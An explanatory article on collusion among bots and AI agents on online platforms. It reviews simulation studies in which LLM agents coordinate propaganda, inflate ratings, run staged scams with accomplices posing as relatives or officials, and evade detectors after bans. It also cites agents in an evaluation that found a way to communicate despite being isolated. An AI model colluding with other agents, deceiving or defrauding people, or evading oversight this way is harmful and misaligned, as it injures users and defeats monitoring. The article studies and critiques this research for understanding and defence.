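# Collusion between bots and the fake data that AI agents produce together

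## What counts as collusion between bots

Collusion between bots is secret coordination among automated accounts that pose as separate users of an online platform. The accounts may vote for one another's posts, review the same product, play the same song or answer the same survey. Each act feeds a platform signal, which is a count or score the platform uses to decide what to show, recommend or pay for. Operators have long run such accounts with simple scripts, and they can now also use AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions.

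Reddit, a discussion site on which users vote posts up or down, is a convenient example of such a signal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, reproduce a ranking rule that Reddit has disclosed, which gives every post a "hot score":

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u is the number of upvotes, d the number of downvotes, t the time of submission in seconds and t₀ a fixed date in December 2005. The formula uses the logarithm of the net votes, so going from one net upvote to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. Since 45,000 seconds are twelve and a half hours, a post with ten net upvotes ranks level with a post that has one and was submitted twelve and a half hours later. If downvotes outnumber upvotes, the time term turns negative and the post drops below every post with a positive balance. A few accounts that vote early can therefore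 lift a new post or bury it.

Counting votes in this way makes sense if each vote carries a separate person's judgment. The averaged guess of a crowd can beat an expert's, but, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out, this depends on the judgments being independent. Simple statistics gives the size of the loss when they are not. Suppose n people rate a product, every rating has the same variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two raters. The average rating then has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), whereas m independent ratings would have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent ratings:

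m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 ratings with r = 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 5 here, so even a million such ratings carry less information than five independent ones.

Honest users are not fully independent either. People tend to like what others have already liked (the "herd effect"), so some correlation is normal, and votes from bots can draw more votes from real people. But collusion also does damage that the formula leaves out, because the formula measures only noise, and colluding accounts all push the score in a direction that somebody chose. If 100 buyers give a product an average of three stars and one operator adds 25 five-star ratings, the average rises to 3.4 and the number of ratings shown rises to 125, so the score looks both better and more certain.

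### Scripted bots and AI agents

A scripted bot follows fixed instructions, such as to repost a given message every hour or to like whatever a given account publishes. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the bots of earlier campaigns as repetitive, brittle and poor at conversation. Human operators were more plausible but slow and expensive, and a small staff could not easily pose as many different people for long.

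An AI agent combines a language model with a persona, a memory and a list of permitted actions. In the simulations in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the persona gives the agent a name, a gender, an age between 18 and 65 and scores on five personality traits. The memory holds what the agent has seen and done, along with its own notes on what worked. At each turn, the program puts the persona, only the memories relevant to the current decision, the posts now in view and the list of actions into one prompt. The model outputs an action, such as commenting on a post, or a decision to do nothing. The program carries out the action, stores the result and starts the next turn.

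In the system that Olejnik and colleagues built, an agent keeps the same identity, role, persona and account throughout a run, while its recent activity, the content it has seen and its trust in various sources change from step to step. Two agents with the same goal but different personas and histories will therefore usually write different replies to the same post. Scripted bots are conspicuous because they tend to share wording and timing, but AI agents may share nothing visible except their goal, so their votes can correlate strongly even when their texts look unrelated.

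### Collusion, inauthentic behaviour and Sybil attacks

Ren and colleagues define collusion as two or more agents secretly coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. The coordination works against the system's goals, such as fairness or safety, and benefits the colluding agents at the expense of others. This definition excludes fans who openly ask each other to vote for a singer, because they are not acting in secret, and moderators who privately agree on how to handle spam, because they serve the system's goals.

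Coordination can be explicit or tacit, a distinction that Ren and colleagues take from the economist Ray Rees. Agents coordinate explicitly through messages or orders, and tacitly when they respond to shared incentives and watch what others do, without communicating directly. The textbook example of tacit coordination is a pair of sellers who each keep prices high because each has learned that a price cut brings retaliation. On a social platform, an agent might notice which posts its allies have liked and like them too, without being told to.

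Whether coordination is explicit or tacit is a separate question from whether a group has a leader. A group with a leader that hands out tasks coordinates explicitly, but a leaderless group can too, if its members exchange messages. The leaderless agents in the experiments of Ren and colleagues share notes, so "decentralised" in that work does not mean "tacit".

Platform companies usually use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" instead. Facebook (2018) used it in July of that year, when it removed 32 pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram, and explained that it did not want anyone to create networks of accounts that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The company did not know who had set up the network, and did not need to know under its rule. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head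 of cybersecurity policy, explained that the company acts on deceptive behaviour regardless of who is speaking or what they say, because most of what manipulation campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from genuine users. He kept the term for campaigns that rely on fake accounts, and classed spam and bought engagement as plain "inauthentic behavior". Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, reported that most of the inauthentic activity they saw was spam with a financial motive.

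The company, now called Meta, has since reworded the rule several times. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. This definition is narrower than the 2018 wording, but in one respect it is wider than the version immediately before it, which also required that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. A network with purely commercial aims could now qualify.

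Critics doubt that any wording can draw a sharp line. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) quotes the legal scholar evelyn douek, who argued in *Slate* that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that all sorts of actors will exploit the ambiguity. The objection is fair. Campaign volunteers who paste the same text on the same morning are coordinating, and a politician whose staff write every post is not fully authentic, yet few people would want a platform to remove either.

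The term "Sybil attack" is older and comes from computer security. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur on peer-to-peer networks, distinguishes an entity, which is an actual participant, from an identity, which is the name or key under which others perceive it. These networks protect themselves through redundancy, for example by storing a file with several participants in case one fails or cheats. If the identities that hold the copies all belong to one entity, this redundancy gives no protection. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. He also calculated that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of its identities being faulty, and each faulty entity can present g identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of its entities being faulty. For example, a system that can tolerate 30 per cent of its identities being faulty can tolerate only 3 per cent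 of its entities being faulty if each faulty entity presents ten identities.

Douceur's main result is that Sybil attacks are always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities, or unless all participants have nearly equal resources and check one another at the same time. He considered the second condition unrealistic in a large system. Two entities can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something together that one could not do alone. Holding many different conversations at once used to be an informal test of this sort because it took many people, but one operator with a language model can now do it.

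The three terms overlap only partly. One person who runs forty fake accounts from a single script mounts a Sybil attack, and the accounts meet Facebook's 2018 definition, but this isn't collusion in Ren and colleagues' sense because only one agent is acting. If forty AI agents run the accounts, each with its own memory and all serving the operator's hidden aim, all three terms apply. Two shopkeepers who secretly agree to vote down a rival from their own genuine accounts are colluding without using false identities.

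### From AI-assisted writing to swarms

Much of the writing on this subject concerns influence operations, organised campaigns to sway opinion by deceptive means, and it often treats any campaign that uses a language model as the work of autonomous machines. Three grades of automation need separating:

| Grade | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted writing | Writes, translates or varies messages | Choose the messages and run the accounts |
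| Centrally managed personas | Gives many accounts distinct characters and texts | Direct the campaign and decide what the accounts do |
| Autonomous swarm | Chooses actions, reads the response, changes tactics and divides the work among accounts | Set the aim and supervise little |

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define the top grade, a malicious AI swarm, as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions. The agents keep persistent identities and memory; coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content; adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses; operate with minimal human oversight; and can deploy across platforms. Older campaigns relied on repetition, manual scheduling and what the researchers call "rigid scripts".

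*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, turns this definition into something researchers could measure. It names five dimensions: multiplicity, coordination, persistence, adaptation and collective agency. Collective agency means that the system itself can distribute tasks, share information and shift its effort. The definition no longer requires the use of several platforms, and it replaces "minimal" human oversight with "some degree of operational autonomy". All five dimensions come in degrees, so a system can be more or less of a swarm.

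The same paper does not count a flood of AI-generated political posts by itself as a swarm, nor a set of synthetic accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule, nor a team of people who use a chatbot to manage many accounts. If the operators stopped giving instructions for a week, centrally managed personas would go quiet or repeat their schedule, while a swarm would carry on and change its tactics as other users responded. Posts alone seldom reveal which would happen, so a count of AI-written messages is weak evidence of autonomy. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms run influence operations at scale.

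The paper's own scale has four levels because it splits the top grade in two. In an adaptive multi-agent campaign, the agents change messages or targets with reduced supervision. In a goal-revising swarm, which the paper treats as speculative, they would also change the campaign's intermediate objectives.

Some operations don't fit neatly into any of the grades. In what researchers call "cyborg propaganda", a central AI system drafts messages and real people post them from their own accounts. These posts are coordinated, but a rule based on false identities, like Meta's current one, would be hard to apply to them because the people are real.

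### How a simulated platform works

Experimenters cannot release colluding agents on a real platform without deceiving its users, so most of them build an artificial one. Experiments on collusion most often build on OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit that Yang and colleagues designed for up to a million agents. A database holds the users, posts, comments, likes and follower links. Each agent starts with a profile, which the experimenters take from real accounts or generate. Time advances in steps that each represent three minutes. A "time engine" stores the probability that each agent is active in each of the 24 hours of the day, and uses these probabilities to decide at random which agents wake up. A recommendation system picks posts for each of these agents. The X version draws on accounts the agent follows and on posts that match its interests, while the Reddit version uses the hot score.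 The agent's language model reads the posts, selects one of 21 actions, such as posting, liking, following, muting or doing nothing, and gives its reasons. The database records the outcome, which changes what other agents will see in the next step. The simulator can run at this scale partly because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, not all agents are active all the time and not every action needs a call to a language model.

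The original OASIS has no way for agents to conspire. Ren and colleagues added group channels and a shared memory. Olejnik and colleagues added a hidden manager that guides the campaign's accounts, and a record of which simulated civilians saw which post. They run the same simulated population with and without the campaign and compare the results.

In such a set-up, unlike in a field study, the experimenter knows which accounts are colluding and can replay events under different rules. The main weakness is that the public is simulated. Olejnik and colleagues state that their measure of influence does not estimate real-world persuasion. The agents that play ordinary users also often run on a single language model, so their judgments may correlate far more than those of real strangers, and Yang and colleagues found their agents more prone to the herd effect than people are. These experiments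 may therefore overstate how much a few planted votes can sway a crowd.

### Fake data and synthetic data

The data that colluding accounts leave behind are fake if someone falsely presents them as records of real people or events. Examples are a review by a buyer who bought nothing, a play that no listener heard, and a survey answer that a program gave as if it were a person. Synthetic data also come from a program, but their makers label them as such. Ren and colleagues, for instance, built a dataset of invented reviews and inflated sales for their fraud experiments and described it as synthetic. If someone posted one of those reviews in a real shop under a customer's name, the same text would be fake data.

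Data can also be fake without containing a false statement. A like contains no statement at all, and a review by an invented person may describe the product accurately. The count of likes or reviews is false because it includes people who do not exist or counts the same person many times.

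## How agents with a shared goal coordinate

An experimenter can separate explicit from tacit coordination by giving every agent the same goal and varying what each one knows about the others. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, where they simulated an election campaign and ran each version of the experiment three times. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran each version ten times for the final paper, which appeared under the same title at the Web Conference in April 2026.

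Fifty agents use a simulated platform modelled on X for 50 steps. Ten are campaign agents, prompted to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they know at the start. The other 40 are organic agents, which stand in for ordinary users. Their profiles are based on real Twitter users who discussed the 2020 US election, and half share the campaign's views while half oppose them. At each step, an agent receives up to 100 posts, half from accounts it follows and half drawn at random from the rest. It can post, comment, re-share, follow another account or stay silent.

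The experiment has three settings:

- **Common goal.** Each campaign agent knows the goal but not who else is working toward it.
- **Known teammates.** The prompt also lists the names of the other nine campaign agents.
- **Periodic discussion.** The agents know their teammates and also meet in a private channel every five steps. They read a summary of how the group's posts have done, and each agent proposes three measures. A separate agent, the "orchestrator", counts how many members suggested each measure and sends the five most popular back to the group.

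No human intervenes during a run.

### What a shared goal achieves by itself

In the three-run version, campaign agents gave 82 per cent of their re-shares to one another in the common-goal setting, 96 per cent when they knew their teammates and 94 per cent when they also held discussions. The ten-run version gives almost the same values:

| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Periodic discussion | For comparison |
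|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares going to fellow campaign agents | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.18 if spread evenly |
| Share of comments going to fellow campaign agents | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.18 if spread evenly |
| Share of follows going to fellow campaign agents | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 if spread evenly |
| Network density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 among organic agents |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 among organic agents |
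| Co-retweet similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 among organic agents |

Network density is the share of possible links within the group that exist, where a link means one agent has commented on or re-shared another's post. To measure text similarity, a language model turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score approaches 1 as two posts get closer in meaning. Co-retweet similarity measures how much two agents re-share the same posts, whoever wrote them.

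The 82 per cent figure is the most surprising of these results because the agents did not know who their teammates were. Each campaign agent shares the platform with 49 others, nine of them in the campaign, so if it spread its re-shares evenly, about 18 per cent (9/49) would go to fellow campaign agents. Learning one another's names raised the figure from 82 to 96 per cent, an increase much smaller than the gap between 18 and 82.

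Agents don't re-share at random, so an even spread is a crude baseline, but the obvious corrections don't explain the gap. If campaign agents re-shared evenly among accounts on their own political side, the share would be 9/29, or 31 per cent. The feed doesn't strongly favour teammates either. Campaign agents direct 27 per cent of their follows to each other, so if all agents posted equally often, teammates would supply less than a quarter of the posts each one sees. Campaign agents might post more than others, but to make up 82 per cent of an evenly drawn feed, each would have to post about twenty times as often as an organic agent. Orlando and colleagues describe no difference in activity settings that would produce this.

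The most likely cause is the hashtag. At the start only campaign agents know it, so an agent searching for the hashtag will find almost only its teammates' posts. Agents that re-share those posts support one another without having to know that a group exists, which would be tacit coordination. This explanation remains a conjecture because the experiment does not include a campaign whose agents share a candidate but no hashtag.

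The comparisons with organic agents need care because the two groups differ in makeup and size. Half of the organic agents oppose the other half, so their posts naturally differ more than those of ten agents that all promote one candidate. The campaign agents' higher text similarity (0.86 against 0.63) therefore reflects their shared assignment at least as much as any coordination. Density also depends on group size, since an agent with nine possible partners can reach most of them far more easily than an agent with 39. Co-retweet similarity is better evidence of coordination. Campaign agents had many posts to choose from, yet their choices overlapped more than twice as much as those of organic agents, even when the campaign agents did not know one another.

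### What names and discussions add

When agents knew who their teammates were, the share of re-shares within the group rose from 83 to 96 per cent and the density from 0.75 to 0.90. Discussions did not raise either figure further. Orlando and colleagues conclude that awareness of teammates produces coordination almost as strong as collective planning does. With ten campaign agents, however, both measures were already close to their maximum of 1 before the discussions began, so they had little room to rise.

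The discussions affected what the agents wrote and which posts they picked. Text similarity rose from 0.87 to 0.91 and co-retweet similarity from 0.30 to 0.35. The agents' proposals repeated a few ideas, such as supporting posts that already did well, keeping to shared themes and phrases, and approaching receptive outsiders. These ideas are common in political marketing and presumably appear often in language models' training data. In the known-teammates setting, by contrast, agents mostly imitated one another. One said it would re-share a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action, but such imitation would produce the overlap that the experiment measured.

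Some of the smaller differences are weak evidence. The paper reports the rise in text similarity from 0.86 to 0.87 as highly significant, but the test treats every pair of posts as a separate observation, even though the same ten agents wrote all the posts in each run. The common-goal figure also fell from 0.89 to 0.86 between the three-run and ten-run versions, a larger change than the reported rise.

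The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 campaign agents and 400 organic agents for 300 steps to test whether group size mattered. Density was much lower, and no longer near its maximum, because each agent had 99 possible partners and only a 4 per cent chance of acting at each step. It rose from 0.028 to 0.044 when agents knew their teammates and to 0.048 with discussions, so knowing the teammates again made most of the difference. Co-retweet similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.32 with known teammates and to 0.40 with discussions. Text similarity was highest in the known-teammates setting, so the claim that discussion makes texts more uniform doesn't hold in the larger group.

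Better coordination brought the campaign modest gains among organic agents. Each campaign post received on average 0.75 re-shares from organic agents in the common-goal setting, 1.02 with known teammates and 1.19 with discussions. Comments stayed at about one for every three posts, and the audience did not become more diverse. The chain of re-shares and replies that followed a campaign post also grew, from an average size of 3.74 to 4.37, but these chains can include the campaign's own re-shares, which may account for part of the growth.

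The hashtag spread quickly among organic agents who already agreed with the campaign. In the three-run version, more than 80 per cent of them adopted it after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts, while opponents needed many more. Using the hashtag doesn't imply approval, since an opponent may use it to argue against it. The share of original posts containing the hashtag rose from 42 to 47 to 54 per cent across the settings. The final paper presents these percentages as averages over ten runs, but they and their standard deviations exactly match the three-run figures, so they were probably carried over from the earlier version.

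Orlando and colleagues caution against reading these numbers as estimates of real-world impact. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the population, far more than in a real campaign, and the platform had no moderators. All agents ran on one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers tried smaller models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the agents often failed to write campaign posts that suited the context.

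### How far the coordination is "emergent"

A pattern is emergent if it arises from agents' interactions and is not in their instructions. Orlando and colleagues use the word in their title, and write that no agent received explicit guidelines for coordination and that the settings differ only in the information available to the agents. The prompts in the paper's appendix do not match this description in at least one of the three settings.

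The common-goal prompt comes closest to producing emergent coordination. It names a candidate and a hashtag and leaves each agent free to choose its actions. It describes the agent as a state-sponsored operator in an "orchestrated influence campaign", which implies that other operators exist, but it includes no instruction to find or support them. Campaign agents still gave more than four-fifths of their re-shares to one another. This pattern is emergent in a weak sense, since an instruction to amplify a hashtag that only teammates use is close to an instruction to amplify teammates.

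The known-teammates prompt lists the agents' teammates and also orders the agents to cooperate with them. It states that they "must actively coordinate" with the listed users, that coordination "is not optional", and that they should always consider how to support what their teammates are doing. The agents received no tactics, so they chose how to coordinate. The rise from 83 to 96 per cent combines the effect of knowing the names with the effect of being ordered to cooperate. A fourth setting, with the names but without the order, would have separated the two.

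This weakens the paper's best-known claim, that revealing who shares a goal is nearly enough for full coordination. The University of Southern California repeated the claim in its own account of the work, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), which called it the most striking finding. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, said there that automated coordination is already technically possible, but stressed that the study was only a simulation. The paper also suggests that a platform may set off organised behaviour merely by showing aligned accounts who their allies are. The common-goal result supports this better than the known-teammates result, because the agents in the common-goal condition had only the public hashtag to go by.

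Similar behaviour need not be coordination. Ten copies of one language model with nearly the same prompt will often do the same thing without responding to one another. To show coordination, an experiment has to show that the agents do respond to one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests for this by comparing groups of agents with baselines that contain no coordination. The agents played a guessing game in which they could not talk to one another and learned very little about how the group was doing. Agents with no special instructions showed group-level patterns over time but little alignment with one another. Giving each agent a persona made the agents differ from one another in stable ways. Their actions complemented one another in pursuit of the goal only when the prompt also told them to think about what the other agents might do.

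The guessing game is very different from an election campaign, but its result is relevant to the prompts that Orlando and colleagues used. One sentence about the other agents can turn a collection of individuals into a group, so when an experiment adds such a sentence along with a list of names, the effect cannot be attributed to the list alone. Agents have also cooperated without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluation organisation METR, describes how agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during an OpenAI evaluation found a way to communicate and worked together.

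### Groups with and without a leader

The orchestrator in the election experiment only tallied the agents' own proposals. Ren and colleagues tested stronger central control, comparing groups whose leader gives orders with groups that have no leader. Their simulated society contains 900 benign and 100 malicious agents. Each agent has a 2 per cent chance of acting at each step, so on average 20 agents act, two of them malicious. Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, a model about a tenth the size of the one in the election experiment. A model this small may be enough because the platform starts with a stock of false stories, and malicious agents can do much of their work by liking and reposting.

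The comparison covers two environments. In the misinformation environment, malicious agents try to get as many users as possible to see and approve of false stories. In the e-commerce environment, malicious buyers purchase malicious sellers' goods and rate them highly, while giving honest sellers' goods low ratings. In an example from the paper, a malicious seller spends half of what a decent product normally costs to make but charges more than that normal cost, so a buyer who trusts the ratings overpays for inferior goods.

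In both environments, the researchers measured harm only by what benign agents did. They counted the likes, reposts and approving comments that benign agents gave to malicious agents' posts, and the money that benign buyers spent on malicious sellers' products. The malicious group therefore couldn't raise its score by liking its own posts or buying its own goods.

In a group with a leader, one agent reviews overall progress, for example by checking which false stories have attracted little attention, and then sends tasks to the members active at that moment. In a leaderless group, each agent can tell which posts in its feed other members have written or reacted to, and decides for itself whether to support them. Malicious agents can also read one another's notes on what worked.

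Leaderless groups did more harm in both environments. Their false stories got more likes, reposts and approving comments, and their sellers had higher sales, revenue and profit. The misinformation result also held when the researchers replaced Qwen with Llama 3.1 8B.

Ren and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Agents that make their own decisions try many different things, so they explore more of the platform, including what its recommendation system rewards. When one finds something that works, the others can learn about it from the notes. Agents under a leader receive similar tasks and come to behave alike, which limits how far their material spreads and how quickly they adapt. Some of the evidence supports this account. When the researchers stopped malicious agents from reading one another's notes, the group did less harm and adapted less well, so shared experience seems to matter.

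The explanation is still a conjecture, because the experiment changed the form of control without varying diversity separately. The leader may have been a poor one, since it ran on a small language model and had to plan for a hundred agents. A more capable model might have assigned more varied tasks. The leader also had little to organise, because only about two members were active at a time. A leader is most useful when many members must act at once, for instance to promote a new post before others bury it.

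The election experiment only partly supports the same idea. Central consolidation of proposals made agents' texts and re-shares more alike in the small group, as the diversity account would predict. But it did not reduce the campaign's reach, since re-shares from organic agents rose slightly. The two experiments used different simulators and different forms of central control, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the election result suggests that uniform behaviour need not reduce a campaign's reach when the shared plan comes from the members' own experience.

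Investigators who break up a network often look for whoever runs it. In a leaderless group, every agent has the goal and the notes, so the group would presumably carry on after losing any one of them. This applies regardless of why leaderless groups did better.

### From one malicious agent to a hundred

Ren and colleagues also studied how harm depends on the number of malicious agents, but they describe the result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they describe a "phase transition" in which adding a single malicious agent reduces misinformation and a significant increase appears only with more than ten. In the results section, they report that likes, comments and reposts rise steadily as the number of malicious agents grows from 1 to 100, with each additional agent adding less as the group becomes large.

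Both descriptions could be true of one curve if misinformation fell when the first agent was added and rose after that. The comparison in the results section runs from 1 to 100 agents, so it can't show a fall between none and one. The measure of harm also counts only reactions to posts by malicious agents, so a society without them would score zero, and adding agents couldn't lower that score. The claim in the introduction must therefore rest on some other measure, which the paper doesn't explain.

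The claim of a threshold at ten agents is weaker, because the curve climbs from the first agent and gradually flattens. In a phase transition, little would change until a critical point, and then a great deal would change at once.

Thresholds are possible in principle. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction among language models can strengthen the biases of single models, create new ones or reverse their preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. But this doesn't establish a threshold in an experiment whose results showed a steady rise.

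The results do support the claim that spreading the same effort over more accounts makes it more effective. The researchers held the number of initial posts constant and report that they also controlled for the malicious agents' total number of interactions. Many agents that each acted rarely still achieved more than one agent that acted often. The researchers attribute this to the recommendation system, since a single agent keeps reinforcing the kind of content it prefers, while many agents reinforce a wider range of content. Limits on likes may also contribute. On most platforms an account can like a given post only once, so a hundred accounts can give it a hundred likes, while one account can give it only one, however active it is. Sybil attacks exploit this advantage, which doesn't require sophisticated coordination.

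### Warning labels and bans

The election experiment had no moderation, but Ren and colleagues tested three countermeasures. With "pre-bunking", benign agents get general advice in advance, such as to check who is sharing a story and whether there is evidence for it. With "de-bunking", from the middle of the run onward, the platform attaches a warning to every post by a malicious agent. With banning, another language model, GPT-4, reads accounts' recent activity every ten steps, summarises the views they express and judges whether they are spreading misinformation. The platform then blocks the accounts it flags.

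Warning labels worked best. With them, false stories spread more slowly and malicious sellers' profits stopped growing. Bans came second and advance advice third. The paper's conclusion that traditional interventions fail because agents adapt therefore goes further than its results support, since warning labels, the most traditional measure, had the largest effect.

These labels were more accurate than any a real platform could issue, because the simulator knew which accounts were malicious and labelled all their posts without error. The researchers therefore present the result as an upper limit. In the misinformation environment, the label also told users that the post spread false information and advised them not to like, share or comment on it. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so a benign agent with this advice in its prompt may comply more readily than a person who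 sees a warning on a screen. The advance advice was also part of the prompt, so the same objection applies to it.

The accuracy of the bans fell from 94.7 per cent in the second round of checks to 91.3 per cent by the tenth. A detector that never flagged anyone would have been right 90 per cent of the time, because 900 of the 1,000 agents were benign at the outset. Recall, the share of malicious agents that the detector catches, is therefore more informative, and it also declined during the run.

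After the warnings appeared, the malicious agents commented less on labelled posts and wrote many more new ones, with more cautious wording. After bans, the remaining agents began to sound more like ordinary users, and the detector missed more of them. The detector judged accounts by the opinions they expressed, which an agent can easily disguise, and did not check whether several accounts kept supporting the same posts.

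The agents' response to bans was partly programmed, although Ren and colleagues write that such patterns arise without explicit programming. After each round, the program gave the surviving agents a list of banned members with examples of their recent actions, and told them to evade detection by avoiding similar behaviour without giving up their purpose. The agents worked out for themselves what to change. A real operator could give its agents the same instructions and information, at least about its own accounts, since it can see which have been suspended and what they had posted.

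## How groups of agents carry out fraud in simulation

In the e-commerce experiment described above, malicious agents profited indirectly, by pushing up the ratings of poor products. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, November 2025) introduces a benchmark in which groups of agents ask their victims for money. The benchmark follows each fraud from a public post through a private chat to a payment, and tests whether malicious agents take more when they can coordinate in private. Ren is also the first author of *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*. Ren and colleagues presented the benchmark at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

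### From a public post to a payment

The benchmark covers 28 types of fraud from a taxonomy published in 2015, including false investments, invented debts, bogus charities and romance scams. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the fraudulent posts, and the researchers kept 2,800 of them, 100 for each type. A standard run has 100 benign and 10 malicious agents. It starts with 140 of these posts, which the program randomly assigns to the malicious agents as their own.

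The platform is a version of OASIS in which agents can send private messages, transfer money, click links and hand over personal information. Every agent acts at every step. Benign agents run on Qwen2.5-32B, and the researchers vary the model behind the malicious agents. Malicious agents see the same kinds of posts as everyone else but can tell which ones come from accomplices.

A malicious agent first attracts attention in public, then builds trust in a private chat and finally asks for money. Accomplices can help at each stage by commenting that an offer worked for them, sharing information about a target, or posing as someone who confirms the story. In one example, a lead agent running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, told its accomplices to play relatives or officials.

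Although Ren and colleagues describe this collaboration as spontaneous, the malicious agents don't have to discover that they have partners. Each agent's prompt identifies it as a member of a malicious group and includes the group's progress and what other members have learned. The agents still decide for themselves whether and how to cooperate.

The benchmark has two measures of success:

R_pop = benign agents defrauded / all benign agents

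R_conv = private conversations that end in fraud / all private conversations between malicious and benign agents

A group that persuades well but talks to few benign agents has a high R_conv, the share of conversations in which the fraud succeeds, but a low R_pop, the share of benign agents defrauded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64 per cent of its conversations and defrauded 17 per cent of the benign agents, while DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60.2 per cent and defrauded 41 per cent.

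### What private coordination adds

To isolate the effect of collusion, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with and without a private channel in which malicious agents could share information and plan:

| | Benign agents defrauded | Conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Without private coordination | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| With private coordination | 41.0% | 60.2% |

Both versions had ten malicious agents with the same goal, so the number of fraudsters doesn't explain the difference. Agents without the channel could presumably still coordinate tacitly, for instance by supporting posts they recognised as an accomplice's. The comparison therefore measures how much explicit coordination adds when agents already share a goal.

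The share of benign agents defrauded rose from 17 to 41 per cent, a factor of 2.4, while the success rate of conversations rose from 35 to 60.2 per cent, a factor of 1.7. The number of victims equals the number of conversations, times the share that succeed, times the number of different victims per successful conversation. If only persuasion had improved, the share of benign agents defrauded would have risen to about 29 per cent. The remaining factor of 1.4 must come from the group holding more conversations or spreading its successes over more agents.

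The split between reach and persuasion is rough. A second agent that vouches for the first widens the group's contact with a victim, but this is measured as better persuasion. Some victims seem to have paid outside the conversations that the researchers counted. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, defrauded 4 per cent of benign agents although its R_conv was zero. The paper doesn't report how many agents DeepSeek-R1 contacted without the private channel, which would show the channel's effect on reach directly.

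The difference of 24 victims is too large to be due to chance if each benign agent decided independently. But the agents shared a platform where one successful post can affect many of them at once, so only repeated runs could show how much the result varies. The paper gives a single figure for each condition. It also makes the comparison only with DeepSeek-R1, the most harmful of the 16 models tested, and a private channel may be less useful to a model that plans poorly.

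### How far a group reaches

For two models, the researchers counted how many malicious agents contacted each benign agent in private:

| Malicious agents in contact with a benign agent | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 84% |
| One | 34% | 10% |
| Two | 22% | 4% |
| Three | 7% | 2% |
| Four or more | 12% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues write that 41 per cent of the victims contacted by DeepSeek-R1 dealt with at least two malicious agents, against 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Those figures are actually shares of all benign agents, including those no malicious agent contacted. Among the agents contacted, the shares are about 55 per cent (41/75) for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 per cent (6/16) for DeepSeek-V3. With both models, malicious agents often worked on the same target together, and the difference between the models is much smaller than reported.

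The groups differed far more in how many agents they reached, which was 75 for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 column implies 24 pairs of a malicious and a benign agent (10 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 3). Eleven successes in 24 conversations would give 45.8 per cent, which matches the model's R_conv in the main results, where it defrauded 11 per cent of the benign agents. If this reconstruction is right, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11 of the 16 agents it contacted, or 69 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41 of 75, or 55 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 did more harm because it talked to nearly five times as many agents.

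DeepSeek-R1's public activity probably helped its agents commit fraud. In a comparison of five models, it produced 396 posts and 1,548 comments, while GPT-4o produced 204 posts and 193 comments. The recommendation system favours recent posts, so an active group keeps its offers visible. Accomplices commented on 15 per cent of the posts by DeepSeek-R1's malicious agents and on 9 per cent of those by DeepSeek-V3's.

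Posting often was not enough to defraud many agents. Agents running Qwen2.5-72B wrote 534 posts, more than those running DeepSeek-R1, but only 113 comments, and they defrauded 2 per cent of benign agents. Another language model reviewed samples of the agents' behaviour and classified 87 per cent of Qwen's samples as needlessly repeating completed steps, compared with 9 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's.

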